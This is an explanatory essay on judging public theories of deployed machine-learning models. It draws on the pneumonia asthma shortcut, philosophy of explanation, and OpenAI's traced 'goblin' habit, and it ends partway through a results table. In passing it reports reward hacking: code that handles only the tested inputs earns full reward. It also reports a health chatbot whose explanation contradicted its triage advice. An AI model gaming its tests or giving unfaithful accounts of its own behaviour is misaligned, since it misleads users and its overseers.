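# What makes a public explanatory theory of a deployed machine-learning model adequate

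## What is a public explanatory theory of a machine-learning model?

A public explanatory theory of a machine-learning model is an openly available account of how the model behaves and why, general enough for people who did not build it to anticipate errors that nobody has seen yet. The phrase does not name a research field. A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from examples. Its developers choose a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes them step by step until the formula's outputs fit the examples well. Knowing the parameters does not tell anyone what the finished model will do with a new input, and the developers of large models often cannot say either. Public explanatory theories matter most for deployed models, meaning models in use by people or institutions, because most of their users did not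 help build them.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, for example, a project in Pittsburgh set out to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely recover at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 adults and tested them on another 4,352. The 14,199 patients came from 78 American hospitals, and about 11% of them died. The records included 46 facts about each patient at admission, such as age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma.

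One method in the project produced readable if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's datasets, this method produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors would expect asthma to raise the risk, and it does for patients outside hospital. The rule still described the records correctly, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. None of the 46 facts recorded the care a patient went on to receive, so the effect of the treatment appeared in the rule as an effect of asthma. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent some of its highest-risk patients home.

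The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums. If the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks surely had too, but nobody could see it by inspecting a network. The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They still decided against using the networks on patients, because the networks might have learned similar patterns that no one had noticed. They went ahead with logistic regression, a simpler model with one visible weight per term.

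Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that is nearly as easy to read and, on these data, slightly more accurate than the alternatives they tried. It adds up a score for each patient:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for a few pairs of facts

Here b is a baseline, each x is one fact about the patient, and each f is a curve learned from the data. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of death. A total of −2.2 means a probability of about 10%, and a total of 0 means 50%. Anyone can plot each curve separately. The asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s, and an expert could set it to zero or redraw it.

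The claim about intensive care has weaker support than the rest of this story. The negative term is visible in the fitted model, but the paper shows no treatment records to support the claim. Caruana had worked on the original project and was well placed to know, but *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) still qualifies the explanation with "presumably" when it retells the case.

### Why the test score did not reveal it

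The asthma pattern is a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold once the model is in use. In Lipton's simpler example, the only orange objects in a collection of photographs are basketballs, so an image classifier trained on it may come to label every orange object a basketball. The classifier will still score well on photographs the developers held back from the collection for testing, because the only orange objects in those are basketballs too.

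The pneumonia data had this weakness. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) reports that one version of the project's rule learner labelled 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk. Fifteen of them died, about 1%, the rate the project's doctors had asked for. But all 1,521 had been in hospital, and Ambrosino and colleagues warn that any model built on these records assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would do no worse at home. Cooper and colleagues (1997) state the same assumption and explain that no ideal dataset would ever replace it, because a trial that sent pneumonia patients home or to hospital at random would be unethical. The assumption seems to fail plainly for patients with asthma, and no amount of testing on more hospital patients would have exposed the failure.

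Better data reduced the uncertainty about how patients would fare at home but did not remove it. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records that included patients whom doctors had treated at home. The best network recommended home treatment for 394 of 686 test patients. Of those 394, 132 had gone to hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how these patients would have fared at home.

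Caruana (2017) told an audience that even if a hospital has data on a million patients and a model with an excellent test score, the model is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. That requirement is open to dispute, since an expert may overlook a bad term in a readable model. But he was right that a high test score doesn't establish safety, because test data drawn from the same source as the training data contains the same shortcuts.

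### From an observation to a theory

"Asthma lowers the predicted risk" is an observation about one model. It becomes a theory when someone adds a cause, a scope and a prediction.

The theory needs to state the model's behaviour exactly. For two patients alike in every other recorded fact, the model assigns the lower risk to the one with asthma. It does so because hospitals gave asthmatic patients more intensive care, which prevented deaths, and the data recorded deaths but not the care.

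Scope means the inputs, uses and model versions for which the theory is claimed to hold. In this case it covers models trained on these hospital records and used to decide whom to admit. The use matters because it determines whether a lower score for asthma is dangerous. The company that collected the records chiefly wanted to compare death rates between hospitals after adjusting for how ill the patients were. A lower score for asthma may be accurate for predicting deaths among patients who will receive the usual hospital care. It becomes dangerous only when someone uses it to withhold from patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

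Stating the cause in general form gives the prediction that the model will make a condition look protective when doctors treat it early or aggressively and the records omit the treatment. Caruana and colleagues suggest that pregnancy, like asthma, might show this effect, and a reader could mark other suspicious conditions on a list before looking at the model. Their fitted model also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, and they suspect the same cause. This is encouraging but not yet a successful prediction, because they proposed the explanation after seeing the model's terms for these two conditions. They call for further investigation before anyone edits the terms.

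The heart-rate term in the same model has a different cause. The database recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero, so 91% of patients have a heart rate of zero and none has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A theory of this term would include the warning that if a hospital enters a patient's true rate of 80, the estimate will have no training data behind it, which someone who knew only about asthma would not guess.

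Philosophers of science have long divided explanations into similar parts. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) distinguish the thing to be explained, the facts and laws that explain it, and the reasoning that connects them. In one classic form, an explanation must contain at least one law-like general statement. Here, the sentence about aggressive treatment serves as that statement, though it describes a tendency that can have exceptions.

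All of this describes the model, not the disease. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves as showing what causes death, because some of the curves would have changed shape if they had added or removed a few facts about each patient and retrained the model, even though the disease itself would have been the same.

### Four things that resemble a theory

The closest thing to a public explanatory theory of a model is an explanation of a single output. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, calls such explanations local and contrasts them with global ones, which describe a model as a whole. Caruana and colleagues give a local explanation for a patient to whom a second model assigned a 93% chance of returning to hospital within 30 days. The largest contributions to that prediction came from the patient's many earlier stays. This explanation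 may be useful to the doctor on the ward, but it does not show which other patients the model scores wrongly.

A chatbot's explanation of its behaviour is also model output, and it may not match that behaviour. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes an asthma scenario in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, listed early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation and then advised waiting instead of seeking emergency care. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what a model does or computes, as opposed to how plausible it sounds.

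A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of test questions or cases. It measures how often the model is wrong but not which cases it gets wrong, so two models with the same score can endanger different people. In the 1997 study, all eight models had error rates within one percentage point of each other. Cooper and colleagues then compared the mistakes of five of them, with each set to predict survival for about 60% of patients. At least one of the five models predicted survival for 144 patients who died. All five made this mistake for only 33 of those patients, and just one model made it for 58.

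A list of known faults locates only the errors that someone has already found. The Pittsburgh team's list for its networks had one fault, which the team knew how to fix. The Mount Sinai finding goes a little further, because it describes a behaviour and roughly where it occurs. According to the study, the tool did well in textbook emergencies such as stroke and badly where the danger was less obvious. The finding doesn't identify a cause, and without one it is hard to predict which other less obvious dangers the tool will handle badly.

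Finally, folk theories are the informal beliefs users form about a system from their own experience. The term comes from researchers who study how people use computers. A nurse who has worked with a risk model for a year may come to feel that it underestimates the risk for people with bad lungs. She might be right, and her hunch might be the first sign of a real fault. But she has seen only her own patients, she has no way to connect the pattern with the training data, and she hasn't specified where the belief stops applying. To turn her hunch into a theory, someone would have to state that connection and those limits, then check them.

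### Where a language model's behaviour comes from

The pneumonia models were trained on one table of data to predict one outcome, whether a patient died or survived. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in several stages, and any stage may cause a given behaviour.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible token, and the training procedure computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters, which lower the average penalty over the whole text. The penalty depends on how probable the model considered the actual next token,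 whether or not the text is true, so the model can learn to give a common mistake a high probability.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers continue training the model on example prompts paired with the responses they want. This dataset is far smaller than the pretraining text, but it shapes how the assistant behaves, including how it answers questions, keeps to a format, and declines some requests.

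Preference training then favours responses that people, or a model of their judgements, rate more highly. In a common version, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a separate reward model that gives each response a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Further training makes high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. Other methods train on the comparisons directly, without a reward model.

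A score that training pushes up in this way is called a reward signal. It can come from people or be computed automatically, for example from the share of tests a program passes or from whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches a known one.

Each training stage can produce its own shortcuts. If raters tend to prefer confident answers because confident answers are usually correct, training will make the model more confident in general, including on questions where it has no basis for confidence. If the automatic tests for a program cover only a few inputs, code that handles only those inputs earns full reward. As in the asthma example, the signal matched the goal in the cases that training covered but not elsewhere. A theory that traces overconfidence to the raters predicts different errors and suggests a different fix than one that traces it to the pretraining text.

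### What "public" adds

The Pittsburgh team could discuss its models with the people who had built them and the doctors who knew the patients, but most users of a deployed model can't consult such people.

*Theory In, Theory Out* (Radford and Joseph, 2020) describes what may follow, drawing on work by Blodgett and colleagues. Social scientists used language-identification software, which had performed well on a wide range of text collections, to remove non-English posts from their Twitter data. The software often failed to recognise African-American English as English, so the resulting studies under-represented Black Americans, although the researchers had meant only to filter out foreign languages. Radford and Joseph argue that this failure could have been predicted from sociolinguistics, because the software relied on short sequences of characters, which written dialects of English need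 not share. They argue this with hindsight, and rely more on knowledge of dialects than of the software. Still, predicting the failure requires only one fact about the model and one about its users' data, and people who know the fact about the data can make the prediction only if someone has published the fact about the model.

Publication also exposes a theory to people with reasons to doubt it. Caruana and colleagues printed the curve for age, which jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. They suggest that the first jump comes from retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second comes from a change in how doctors treat the very old or is an accident of the model. A geriatrician or an insurance economist can dispute these explanations, and a group with other pneumonia records can look for the same jumps.

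A public theory also has to be understandable to the people who use it. Erasmus and colleagues hold that complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation, which may be right for a philosophical definition. But a hospital deciding whom to send home needs an account that its own staff can follow. How well they must understand it and how accurate it must be depend on the decision they have to make.

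## What would make such a theory adequate?

Whether a theory is adequate depends on what its users want to do with it. If a theory of the pneumonia model left out asthma, it could be adequate for a company comparing hospitals' death rates but inadequate for a hospital deciding whom to admit.

### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in *Model Evaluation* that people should judge a scientific model by its fitness for a particular purpose, which she distinguishes from how accurately it represents its target. The same model can be inadequate for one question and acceptable for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes an example from climate science. Scientists gave some models in an international collection called CMIP6 less weight, or none, when they estimated future warming, but not when they estimated some other variables.

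Explanatory pragmatism, which the philosopher Rune Nyrup has helped to develop, applies similar thinking to explanations of AI. Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026) summarises it as the view that explaining is a goal-directed activity in a particular situation. The same explanation may work for a radiologist but not for her patient, because they know different things and face different decisions.

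Taken too far, this would let a false but reassuring account count as a good explanation whenever it suited its audience. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sets a sensible limit by accepting that audience and purpose help determine the question, but not that they can make any answer correct. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the applicant asks what small change would have reversed the decision. The answer depends on where the model's boundary between approval and refusal lies, regardless of what the applicant wishes.

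A harder problem arises when the people who produce something don't know who will use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues that separating those who generate data from those who use it can keep adequacy for purpose from being a good tool for evaluation. Her example comes from the computational study of microbes, but people who publish a theory create the same separation deliberately, since they write for strangers whose purposes they can only partly foresee. They can still report how well the theory does on different kinds of question and let each user judge whether it is adequate for their purpose, which requires a more exact definition of adequacy.

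### Expected error over a user's questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper's main concern is that interpretability methods can produce equally baseless findings, even for networks with random weights. To make such findings testable, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation as a surrogate, meaning a simpler model that people use to answer questions about the original one. Judging a surrogate then requires three choices:

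- a distribution of queries, written μ, which fixes what people ask about the model and how often. A query might concern the model's output on a new input, or its output after someone forces an internal value to a chosen number.
- a class of admissible explanations, such as lists of at most ten if-then rules.
- a measure of discrepancy, written D, which fixes how much it matters when the explanation gives a different answer from the model.

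The score of an explanation e is its expected discrepancy:

L(e) = average of D(q(M), Sₑ(q)) over queries q drawn from μ

Here q(M) is the true answer to the query for model M, and Sₑ(q) is the answer that follows from the explanation. If D is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L(e) is the share of queries on which the explanation is wrong. The residual risk is the lowest L(e) that any admissible explanation can reach. If it is high for ten-rule lists, no ten-rule list explains this model well, and researchers need to allow longer lists or a different form of explanation. Several rival explanations may share the lowest L(e).

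A theory is adequate for a user if its expected discrepancy over the queries that user faces is below the level the user can tolerate when making decisions.

A theory's error rate can depend heavily on the mix of queries, as an invented example shows. Suppose theory A of a medical model wrongly predicts the model's behaviour on 2% of ordinary queries and 60% of rare ones. At a general hospital where 1% of queries are rare, the theory is wrong in 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0258 of cases, or about 2.6%. At a specialist clinic where half of the queries are rare, it is wrong in 0.50 × 0.02 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.31 of cases, or 31%. A cruder theory B that is wrong on 5% of both kinds of query would be wrong more often than A at the hospital but less often at the clinic.

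| Invented example | General hospital (1% rare) | Specialist clinic (50% rare) |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A: wrong on 2% of ordinary and 60% of rare queries | 2.6% | 31% |
| Theory B: wrong on 5% of both | 5% | 5% |

The hospital should prefer A and the clinic should prefer B. The theories do equally well for a user with about 5.2% rare queries. If theory A is published with only the average from a test with few rare queries, the clinic cannot work out its own error rate. If the 2% and the 60% are published separately, any user who knows roughly what share of its queries will be rare can do the calculation. Separate figures largely answer Wallis's objection, though they do not help users whose queries are unlike any in the test.

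Changing the measure of discrepancy can also reverse the ranking. Suppose that a wrong prediction on a rare query does 50 times as much harm as one on an ordinary query. For the general hospital, theory A's expected harm is then 0.0198 from ordinary queries plus 0.30 from rare ones, or about 0.32 in total. Theory B's is about 0.07, so the hospital should switch to B. Rare queries make up 1% of the hospital's queries but about 94% of A's expected harm.

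The mathematics does not require researchers to choose their queries fairly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that they could pick a set on which their preferred explanation scores best, and it asks them to publish the choice so that readers can see what they assumed. Once they have fixed the queries, the admissible explanations and the measure of discrepancy, it is a matter of fact which explanation scores best.

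The framework leaves out what people understand from an explanation, as the paper acknowledges. The term Sₑ(q) stands for the answer that follows from the explanation, but a hurried nurse may reach a different one. For a public theory, the relevant answer is the one the intended user reaches from it in the time available. An explanation can have zero discrepancy by the original formula and a very high discrepancy by this stricter standard.

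### Why a complete record is not enough

The clearest example of an accurate but poor explanation is a complete computational trace, which lists every calculation a network performs between an input and its output. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note that such a trace is accurate and causal, and even proves that the network gives this output for this input. They still consider it a poor explanation because it is as complicated as the network itself, treats each input separately and offers no new predictions.

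A trace is too large to be useful to a reader. A typical language model with a billion parameters performs roughly two billion multiplications and additions for each token. Someone who checked one operation per second, day and night, would need more than 60 years for a single token. Including the training data and the training process would make the trace even longer. Räz denies that such a full history is an explanation at all, because nobody could grasp it.

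A trace would also omit facts that a reader needs. If one of the Pittsburgh networks gave a patient with asthma a low risk score, the trace would contain every weight that contributed to the score but nothing about intensive care, because the hospitals' treatment decisions were not inputs to the network.

People with access to a model can skip the trace and run the model to get its exact output for any case they think of. But there are far too many possible cases to try them all, and running the model doesn't show which ones deserve attention. A theory about omitted treatments, for example, gives a doctor a reason to try a case in which the patient is pregnant.

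### Broad theories and patched ones

A short account can be as unhelpful as a trace if its authors merely fitted it to what they had already seen. Philosophers call an addition to a theory ad hoc when its only purpose is to save the theory from an observation that conflicts with it. To separate good explanations from ad hoc ones, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list about a dozen "explanatory virtues", properties they consider signs of truth. They wrote the list for mechanistic interpretability, which studies neural networks through causal accounts of their internal computation, but most of the virtues apply to any theory of a model. They rank simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important.

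Fruitfulness is the probability that an explanation gives to observations its authors did not have when they wrote it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish it from accuracy, the probability that the explanation gives to the observations they did have. An explanation is hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, if nobody can improve it with a small edit. More precisely, no small edit should raise the value of

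log(accuracy) − complexity

Suppose that both terms are in bits, so the logarithm has base 2, and that someone saves a theory by adding an exception. The exception takes 20 bits to write down and makes the known observations 32 times as probable. Since 32 is 2⁵, the first term rises by 5 while the complexity rises by 20, so the theory's value falls by 15 even though it fits the data better.

The pneumonia model shows the difference. One person might list asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain as conditions that each lower the predicted risk. Another might offer the general theory that unrecorded treatment makes a condition look protective. Both accounts fit the three known terms. If pregnancy turned out to raise the predicted risk, the first person would add it to the list. The second person's theory would be in doubt, unless independent evidence showed that doctors had not treated pregnant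 patients more aggressively. The general theory is worth having because it risks being wrong about conditions nobody has checked, and so gives readers some idea of what to expect from them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an old example of a generalisation that doesn't extend to new cases. Even if all the members of a certain school board in 1964 were bald, that would be no reason to expect the next member to be bald. A list of a model's known faults has the same limitation.

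They also measure how well an explanation ties observations together. For example, a theory might give each of two conditions a 50% chance of looking protective, but attribute both effects to one unrecorded treatment, so that either both occur or neither does. The probability of observing both is then 50%, compared with 25% if the effects were independent. The shared cause doubles the probability, a gain of one bit.

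Simplicity is the weakest evidence of truth among these virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe several ways to measure it, such as counting a theory's assumptions or finding the shortest program that could produce it. These measures can rank the same theories differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has not settled on one. Trained models also don't have to be simple. In the pneumonia model, the asthma and heart-rate terms had unrelated causes, so a simpler theory that gave both the same cause would be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that simplicity and similar virtues sometimes fail to single out one of several incompatible explanations. These virtues are good reasons to test one theory before another, but only fruitfulness depends on how well a theory handles cases its authors had not seen.

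### Does it have to be true?

Philosophers often require every statement in a scientific explanation to be true, a condition known as factivity. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that no explanation of an opaque neural network can meet this condition. He is replying to Erasmus and colleagues, who suggest that a full list of a network's weights could function as a scientific law.

Páez's strongest objection is that a list of a network's weights is not a law, because it collects particular facts about one network and has no general form. He adds that people cannot follow how each input affects the output, because the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. These are good reasons to deny that the list helps anyone understand the network, but they do not show that it is false.

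He defends the stronger conclusion by arguing that nobody can verify which parameters a network is using, since many different settings would perform equally well. This seems mistaken. Because equivalent settings exist, the training data could not have singled out one of them in advance, but anyone with the model file can read the setting that training produced. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat as their field's starting point that researchers know a network's weights exactly and still do not understand the network. Outsiders can't inspect a commercial model's weights when its developer keeps them secret, but the obstacle is the developer's policy.

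Páez's own solution is to give up the truth requirement and look for understanding, which people demonstrate by what they can do. Someone who understands a model can work out what it would have done with a different input, or can repair it, or even exploit it. A simplified account of the model then only has to be "true enough", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. One advantage is that researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict the model's behaviour on new cases.

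Räz keeps more of the original requirement. He thinks an explanation must be both based on facts and understandable, and that these demands conflict because every simplification that helps the reader loses some truth. He sees no easy solution for non-experts. A simplified version misleads them if they don't know what it omits, but a full list of omissions overloads them with the detail it was meant to spare them. An expert who explains the gaps in person can help, but this takes much more effort.

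Readers of a public theory usually have no expert on hand, so the practical question is which falsehoods matter. A rounded number in a risk curve may affect no decision, while a false statement about a cause may go unnoticed for years and then do serious damage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness explains why. An account is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the model.

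Suppose a hospital's network gives low risk scores to patients with asthma. One account attributes this to the asthma entry in the records, and another to a combination of other entries, such as wheezing and age, that together predict asthma. The two accounts might make the same predictions for ordinary patients. The hospital then deletes the asthma entry to make the network safe. This solves the problem if the first account is right, but if the second is right, the network goes on underestimating the risk while the staff believe they have fixed it. Behavioural faithfulness is enough for a user who only wants to know which outputs to distrust, but anyone who plans to change the model, its inputs or its training data needs a true account of the cause.

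Even a true account of a network may not cover the product that people use. A chatbot combines a network with rules for choosing among probable tokens, and often with search or other tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that explanations of the network alone can be inadequate when its relationship to the surrounding system is complicated. For example, a search tool that returns an outdated medical guideline could cause an error that no study of the network would have predicted.

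### Rudin's objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a more radical conclusion from the gap between explanations and models. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote in 2019, in a passage that Páez quotes. She argues that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore disagree with the model somewhere, possibly about the patient being assessed. Rudin recommends that people making high-stakes decisions use models they can read directly, such as short lists of rules, instead of explaining opaque ones.

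Her "must" is slightly too strong. An explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, someone can correctly report that a model's asthma term is negative without making any claim about age. A needlessly large network might also compute a simple function that a short rule could match exactly. Neither exception does much to support the use of opaque models, because an account that omits age doesn't help answer a question about age, and anyone who found a short rule that matched the network could use the rule instead.

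The main reply is that readable models may predict less well. Räz calls this another loss of truth, since a less accurate model misrepresents the world even if people can describe the model perfectly. In a hospital, it would mean more wrong decisions about patients. But he concedes that recent results suggest similar performance on tabular data, where each column has a clear meaning, and that people should then choose the readable model. The pneumonia records are tabular, and the readable model was no less accurate on them.

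A group that included Rudin built short rule lists from data to estimate the risk of stroke. The lists performed about as well as one standard opaque method and not much worse than another. Páez cites them as simplified stand-ins for opaque models, but they were built to make predictions in their own right, so they are better evidence for Rudin's position than for his.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, replies that science routinely relies on approximations, and proposes "bounded factivity", which means truth within limits that researchers state openly and check by experiment. This is a reasonable standard for a public theory, and it would exclude an account whose authors do not know where it fails. Oh's comparison with human experts is less persuasive. People trust the decisions of a chess master or an experienced doctor because of a good track record, even when the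 expert's explanations are partly made up afterwards. That record gives them no reason to trust the explanations, and the studies Oh cites found that what experts paid attention to often differed from the reasons they gave. Oh also limits the argument to predictive models in scientific research and excludes generative models, which include chatbots.

Users of a readable model can see how it computes its predictions, but they still need a theory of where its patterns came from and in which uses those patterns will fail. The asthma rule was readable, but only people who knew how hospitals treated asthma could see that it was dangerous.

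Rudin's advice is therefore sound wherever a readable model performs about as well as an opaque one, as often seems true for tables of patient records or loan applications. The advice is harder to follow for free text. A hospital that wants software to summarise doctors' notes cannot replace a language model with ten rules. It can keep the language model away from decisions where an undetected error would be serious, or it can rely on an approximate theory that has been tested to find where it fails. In the invented example, theory A was wrong on 60% of rare queries, but staff who could recognise a rare query would know to ignore the theory and check the case themselves.

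### Six criteria

The strengths and failures of these accounts suggest six criteria for a public theory of a deployed model. How strictly each applies depends on the decision at stake.

- Scope: the authors name the model version, the system around it, and the inputs and uses that the theory covers. Users can recognise a case that falls outside those limits.
- Faithfulness: within the scope, the theory's answers match the model's behaviour closely enough for the user's decisions. The authors report error rates separately for different kinds of query, including rare ones.
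- Causal support: if the theory names a cause, someone has changed that cause and observed the predicted change in behaviour. A user who only needs a warning can do without this, but someone who intends to repair the model cannot.
- Prediction: the theory has consequences for cases its authors have not examined, and these are specific enough to turn out wrong.
- Usability: the intended readers can work out correct answers from the theory with the knowledge and time they have.
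- Openness to checking: people who did not write the theory, including those who doubt it, can get the access and materials they need to test it.

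## How do researchers trace a behaviour to the training data and objective?

Causal support is probably the hardest of the six criteria to meet for a language model. Several stages of training could have produced the same habit, and repeating any of them is expensive. Researchers therefore start with evidence that is easier to gather, such as where the habit is most common and what the training data contain. They then run experiments on training itself only for the explanations this evidence doesn't rule out. When OpenAI looked for the origin of a strange verbal habit in its models, it published almost no evidence from training experiments.

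### Why ChatGPT mentioned goblins

In April 2026 it became public that the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, told the model never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI explained the instruction the day after Wired reported it, according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI's explanation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), traces the model's goblin mentions to a reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on scores for its own responses.

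The words "goblin" and "gremlin" first attracted attention in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in a check of the model's verbal tics. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The timing suggests that the new model caused the increase, though people may also have started asking about different things. We also can't tell from the percentages how common either word was.

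A much stronger clue appeared after GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which added a system prompt, meaning standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts. These instructions asked for a playful, unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but held 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of the mentions by its share of the responses gives

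Nerdy responses: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

The average response with the Nerdy personality had about 78 times as many mentions as the average response without it.

OpenAI used this concentration to reject the idea that the models had picked up an internet trend, which should have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. That argument seems sound, but the concentration has other possible explanations. A prompt that asks for playful language might produce mentions of goblins without any special reward, and OpenAI accepts that the prompt explains part of the habit. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. Sending the model the same questions with and without the prompt would control for this difference in topics. Repeating the test on a copy saved before the personality training would help show how much the prompt does without the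 reward.

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI had Codex compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. Comparing responses to the same task is good design because it rules out the possibility that creatures just appear more often in tasks where scores are high. But 76.2% is a share of datasets and does not measure how large the advantage was. The figure would also be more informative alongside the same comparison for other words. If "wizard" had a similar advantage, the reward favoured playful writing in general rather than goblins and gremlins specifically.

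The audit could explain goblins under the Nerdy prompt but not elsewhere. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without that prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. This would be expected if training had made the words more likely under every prompt. For example, adding 0.69 to the log-odds of a rare word roughly doubles its rate, whether it started at 4% of responses or 0.05%. Since OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, the parallel rise is good evidence that the reward's effect spread to other prompts. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had shown that no other reward in the same training run favoured the words.

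OpenAI also proposes a feedback loop. The reward favours playful responses, some of which contain goblins, so the model writes more of them. Developers then use some of these responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which strengthens the habit in the next round of training. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". The loop requires such examples, but the post gives no count of them and no comparison with earlier models' data, so it doesn't show how much difference the loop made.

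GPT-5.5 is an imperfect natural experiment. OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did even without that personality. This fits the loop, but the Nerdy reward may have acted on GPT-5.5 directly, without recycled data. OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause, and the post does not say that this training left out the reward.

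The company's remedies don't show what caused the habit either. It retired the Nerdy personality in March, and GPT-5.4 Thinking's mentions then fell, but retirement removed the prompt and left the trained model unchanged. On the figures above, moving every Nerdy user to ordinary responses would cut mentions by about 66% whatever had caused the habit. For later training, the company removed the reward and also filtered out data with creature words, so if goblins then disappear, nobody will know which change was responsible. The post reports no pair of training runs that differed only in the reward.

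Press reports left out some of this uncertainty. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* presents the feedback loop as a fact, while OpenAI wrote that the evidence "suggests" transfer. Mother Jones describes the reward as reflecting the rankings of human evaluators, but OpenAI's post does not say that people gave the scores. Who or what gave them matters for predicting the next tic, because an automatic scorer and human raters are likely to have different biases.

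### Tests by outsiders

One of the earliest outside tests seemed to be evidence against training as the cause. The forum post *goblin mode 24 hours later* describes sending short questions to five GPT models, ten times per question. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked for a creature beginning with G, a favourite word of the form "g…n", or topics in a chat about fantasy. GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" as its favourite word eight times out of ten. The post concludes that the results went against preference training as the cause, and leans towards a weak state that coding personas sometimes trigger.

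The test, which the author calls surface-level, was too small to support that conclusion. If 1% of a model's responses mentioned goblins, ten responses would contain none about 90% of the time. Even if 25% did, ten responses would contain none about 6% of the time. The author also drew queries from the wrong distribution, in the last section's terms, because the questions asked for single words or topics, while the habit OpenAI described appeared in metaphors.

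Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger, went through old chats and found "gremlin" in November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" in March 2025, both well before GPT-5.1. One person's chats can't establish a trend, but they are consistent with OpenAI's remark that the pattern may have started earlier. Reinforcement learning can only reward a word that the model already produces sometimes, so an older, weaker habit doesn't contradict the theory, though it makes "amplified" a safer description of what training did than "created".

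*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a controlled test of how such a habit spreads. The researchers had a model answer thousands of ordinary questions under an instruction to always include the word "Goblin". They then fine-tuned small open models on the answers, placing the same system prompt before every example, and measured how often the word appeared under that prompt and under others. The results below are averages over three prompts other than the default, which has no added system prompt.

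| Goblin training | Goblin rate under the chosen prompt | Goblin rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the default only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the chosen prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Under the default, then the chosen prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

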